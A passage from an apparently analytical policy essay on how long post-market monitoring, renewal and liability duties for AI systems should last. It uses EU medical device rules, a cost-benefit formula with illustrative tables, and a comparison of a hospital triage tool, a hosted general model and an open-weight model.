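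MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, supports the change and calls the five-year cycle "an artificial bottleneck". It argues that annual audits, continuing surveillance and advance approval of substantial changes provide enough oversight, and that less paperwork makes real safety signals easier to spot.

Doctors and consumer groups doubt this. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) accepts that automatic renewals create unnecessary work, but says that routine audits mostly examine a company's quality management, not how its device performs in patients. In *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026), BEUC objects that the proposal does not make clear how often periodic reviews would happen. BEUC would keep the first five-year limit, then allow a device that passed its reassessment to receive a certificate with no end date, unless the reviewers had reasons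 to set another one. In a shorter paper, BEUC (2026) adds that the first reassessment prevents too much reliance on less thorough checks after release.

Industry has a financial interest in fewer renewals, but the bottleneck is a real concern. Suppose regulators certify 100 new products a year and all of them stay on the market. With renewals every five years, reviewers face 100 renewals in the sixth year, 200 in the eleventh and 300 in the sixteenth. Under BEUC's compromise, the number stays at around 100. With too few reviewers, hospitals could lose a safe tool only because its renewal hasn't been reviewed yet. Regulators could prevent this by letting a permission continue until they decide, provided the application arrived on time, but a failing tool would then also stay in use during the delay.

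BEUC's compromise suits hip implants better than AI models. If an implant performs well for five years, that gives some reason to trust identical ones. But a model can pass its only reassessment and start failing the next year, when it is used on a new group of patients.

EU medicines law has also moved away from renewals. EMA says the new law will avoid unnecessary paperwork by making authorisations last indefinitely unless its scientific committees require a renewal for safety reasons. The European Parliament approved the law in November, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). The change counts against expiring permissions because it comes from a regulator with long experience of renewals. But the molecule in a medicine stays the same and companies keep submitting safety reports, so the precedent applies less to a product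 that its maker rewrites several times a year.

### Monitoring that tapers and returns

Safety reports on medicines become less frequent as evidence accumulates, and monitoring of AI could follow the same pattern if it could also increase again when needed. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* uses the example of Consent-GPT, an AI that discusses consent to treatment with patients. At first, clinicians would evaluate every conversation. Later, they might review only those that the AI, a clinician or the patient had flagged as difficult. That would save a lot of work but miss cases where the AI was confidently wrong and nobody noticed, so clinicians should also check a small random sample.

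Some people who worry about overregulation also support this kind of rule. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues that checks before release are necessary but not enough, because an AI device's unpredictable behaviour may take time to appear. It also warns that badly designed rules could delay lifesaving products, so it proposes low-cost surveillance, including periodic retesting, only for devices whose unpredictability creates a meaningful risk to patients.

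Light monitoring may miss the change that should bring back full monitoring. If a hospital cuts its checks from 5% of uses to 1%, the first fault it catches will on average be the hundredth to occur instead of the twentieth.

But some triggers don't depend on catching faults. A provider knows when it releases an update or gains a new hospital as a customer. Liu and Liu would require a review when there is a material change in a system's model, supplier, data, patients, purpose, workflow or independence. They would also treat rising complaints and repeated overrides by clinicians as warning signs. A named person outside the team that runs the system could start a review, which helps if the team is reluctant to do so. Liu and Liu present these as proposals that still need evaluation.

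*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aircraft certification. A document that approves an AI system should list the events that end its validity and name the person who must start a new review. It should also set a maximum interval after which a review is due even if nothing has happened. This helps guard against drift, which may produce no event that anyone notices. The paper says no current AI governance instrument contains such a declaration, though the EU's Code of Practice comes close by combining yearly reviews with earlier ones after incidents and changes in use.

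The triggers must not be too sensitive. If every routine update restored full monitoring, a provider that updated its model every ten weeks would never reach the lighter stage. Rerunning a stored set of test cases may be enough for a small update, while a new use or a new patient population needs fresh checks.

### When monitoring is worth its cost

None of these rules compares the cost of monitoring with the harm it prevents, but the earlier test for security fixes can be adapted to do so. Let N be the number of uses in a year, r the chance that a use causes harm, L the average loss from each harm, s the share of harm that monitoring prevents, and C the yearly cost of monitoring. Another year of monitoring is worth its cost if

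N × r × L × s > C

Suppose people use a system 2,000,000 times a year, one use in a million causes harm, and each harm costs €500,000. Without monitoring, the system would cause two harms a year, costing €1,000,000. If monitoring costs €150,000 a year and prevents 40% of those losses, it saves €400,000, well above its cost.

If use then halves every year, the benefit falls to €200,000 in the second year and €100,000 in the third, when it no longer covers the cost of monitoring. Monitoring breaks even at 750,000 uses a year.

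Now suppose that the harm rate doubles every year while use halves, perhaps because the remaining customers use the system on people unlike those in its training data. The benefit of monitoring stays at €400,000 a year and never falls below the cost, so a shrinking number of users is not enough to justify stopping. By the eleventh year, though, the system would have fewer than 2,000 uses a year and harm someone in about one of every 1,000. The calculation would still justify monitoring it, but an authority should have withdrawn it long before.

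The same method can show when to taper. Suppose a lighter programme costs €50,000 a year and prevents 25% of the harm. The table shows each programme's net benefit (the harm it prevents minus its cost) if use halves every year.

| Year | Full monitoring | Light monitoring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €250,000 | €200,000 | Full |
| 2 | €50,000 | €75,000 | Light |
| 3 | −€50,000 | €12,500 | Light |
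| 4 | −€100,000 | −€18,750 | Neither |
| 3, if the harm rate has risen to four per million | €250,000 | €200,000 | Full |

If the harm rate stays steady, the provider should cut back monitoring after one year and stop after three. If a new use quadruples the harm rate in the third year, full monitoring becomes the better choice again. A fixed term of one year or three would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

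### What the calculation leaves out

The harm rate is the hardest number to find, and monitoring is the main way to find it. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 90% chance that its system causes harm once in ten million uses, and a 10% chance that it does so once in 100,000. At 2,000,000 uses a year, full monitoring is worth €40,000 a year in the first case and €4,000,000 in the second. The average is €436,000, so the provider should monitor even though the monitoring will probably prove unnecessary. A year of careful monitoring should also reveal which case is true, because the more dangerous system would cause about twenty harms in that time. A provider that finds none has good reason to cut back.

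For the most advanced general-purpose models, even rough odds like these are guesses. Ziosi and colleagues find that rapid technological change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks. Rare disasters make the problem worse. A one-in-a-billion chance of a €10 billion disaster adds €10 to the expected loss from every use, twenty times the 50 cents in the example. A provider could monitor hundreds of millions of uses without learning whether the risk existed.

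The calculation also leaves out who bears the loss. As with security fixes, a provider that pays for only a small part of the harm will want to stop monitoring too early. The people who then lose protection may be those least able to switch, such as patients of a hospital that cannot afford a newer tool.

The calculation also omits deterrence. A company that expects somebody to find its system's faults, or expects to pay for them, has a reason to test more carefully before release. Because the calculation counts only the harm that monitoring prevents after release, it undervalues a long duty.

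Liability may need to outlast monitoring. In the third year of the example, when full monitoring is no longer worth its cost, the system still causes one harm every two years on average. Ending the monitoring saves €150,000 a year, but ending liability saves little beyond legal and insurance costs, because it mainly moves the loss from the company to the injured person. Some injuries also appear long after anyone could have prevented them. The EU allows up to 25 years for claims over injuries that are slow to appear, and heise's *EU directive* reports that members of the European Parliament initially pushed for up to 30.

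### Three systems released on the same day

Suppose three providers each release a system on 1 March 2029. The first is the triage tool, which its maker expects hospitals to use for eight years. The last hospital switches it off on 31 August 2037. The second is a general-purpose model that its provider hosts until retiring it on 1 August 2030. The third is an open-weight model, and people are still running copies of it in 2050.

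| Rule | Triage tool | Hosted general model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of five years | Ends 1 March 2034, while hospitals still use the tool | Ends 1 March 2034, long after the model's retirement | Ends 1 March 2034, while copies remain in use |
| Expected time in use | Ends 1 March 2037 | Ends when the provider expects to retire the model | Depends on a guess |
| While the provider keeps control | Ends when the provider can no longer supply updates | Ends 1 August 2030, if control means running the service | Covers warnings and new versions, but not existing copies |
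| While anyone uses the system | Ends 31 August 2037 | Ends 1 August 2030 | No known end |
| Expiring permission | Hospitals must stop using the tool if renewal fails | The provider must switch the model off if renewal fails | Can stop official downloads and commercial hosting, but not private copies |
| Tapering with triggers | Full monitoring returns when a new hospital joins or the patients change | Frequent updates leave little time to taper | The developer can respond to new attacks, but cannot see most new uses |

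For the triage tool, tapering with triggers fits best, because the provider knows its customers and each new hospital changes the risk predictably. The duty should last until the last hospital stops using the tool, but the work can decrease before then. Suppose one ranking in 100,000 causes harm, and the other invented figures stay the same. Full monitoring is then worth its cost for three hospitals with 100 patients a day each, but not quite for two. When only two remain, the provider could switch to the lighter programme, which is still worth its cost. For a single hospital, the lighter programme would prevent about €46,000 of harm a year at a cost of €50,000, so the provider would have to reduce the work further or offer that hospital a replacement.

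An expiring permission would add a check that doesn't depend on the provider noticing a problem. It makes most sense for tools that act with little supervision, as long as the hospital has another option if renewal fails.

The hosted model is an easier case. Control and use end on the same day, and with hundreds of millions of users, monitoring costs very little per use, so there is little reason to stop before the model is retired. A five-year term would add more than three years in which the provider had nothing to monitor. If the term applied to each model separately, it would also fail to cover whether the next model makes the same mistakes, which is what matters most to customers. The monitoring plan should therefore cover the whole service and carry over the list of known faults from one model to the next. The provider still needs to keep enough records for people harmed before the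 model was retired to bring claims.

No rule works well for the open-weight model. Its developer can't do the calculation properly because it doesn't know how many times the model is used, and it can prevent little of the harm because many people will never install a corrected version. But the developer's remaining duties can be cheap. Suppose that watching for newly published attacks and posting warnings costs €20,000 a year. If the model has 2,000,000 uses a year and the other numbers from the first example apply, this work is worth its cost as long as it prevents at least 2% of the harm. A minimum term for this work, which a serious new attack could extend, would require more of the developer than a strict control rule would, but the developer could still comply.

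An expiring permission could bind companies that sell access to an open model, but not someone running a private copy. The nearest thing to a self-enforcing expiry date is a chip licence described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). The licence lets an AI chip perform a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. This is mainly useful against stolen or smuggled chips. As described, the limit applies to the whole chip, so using it to retire one dangerous model would also stop everything else running on the same hardware.
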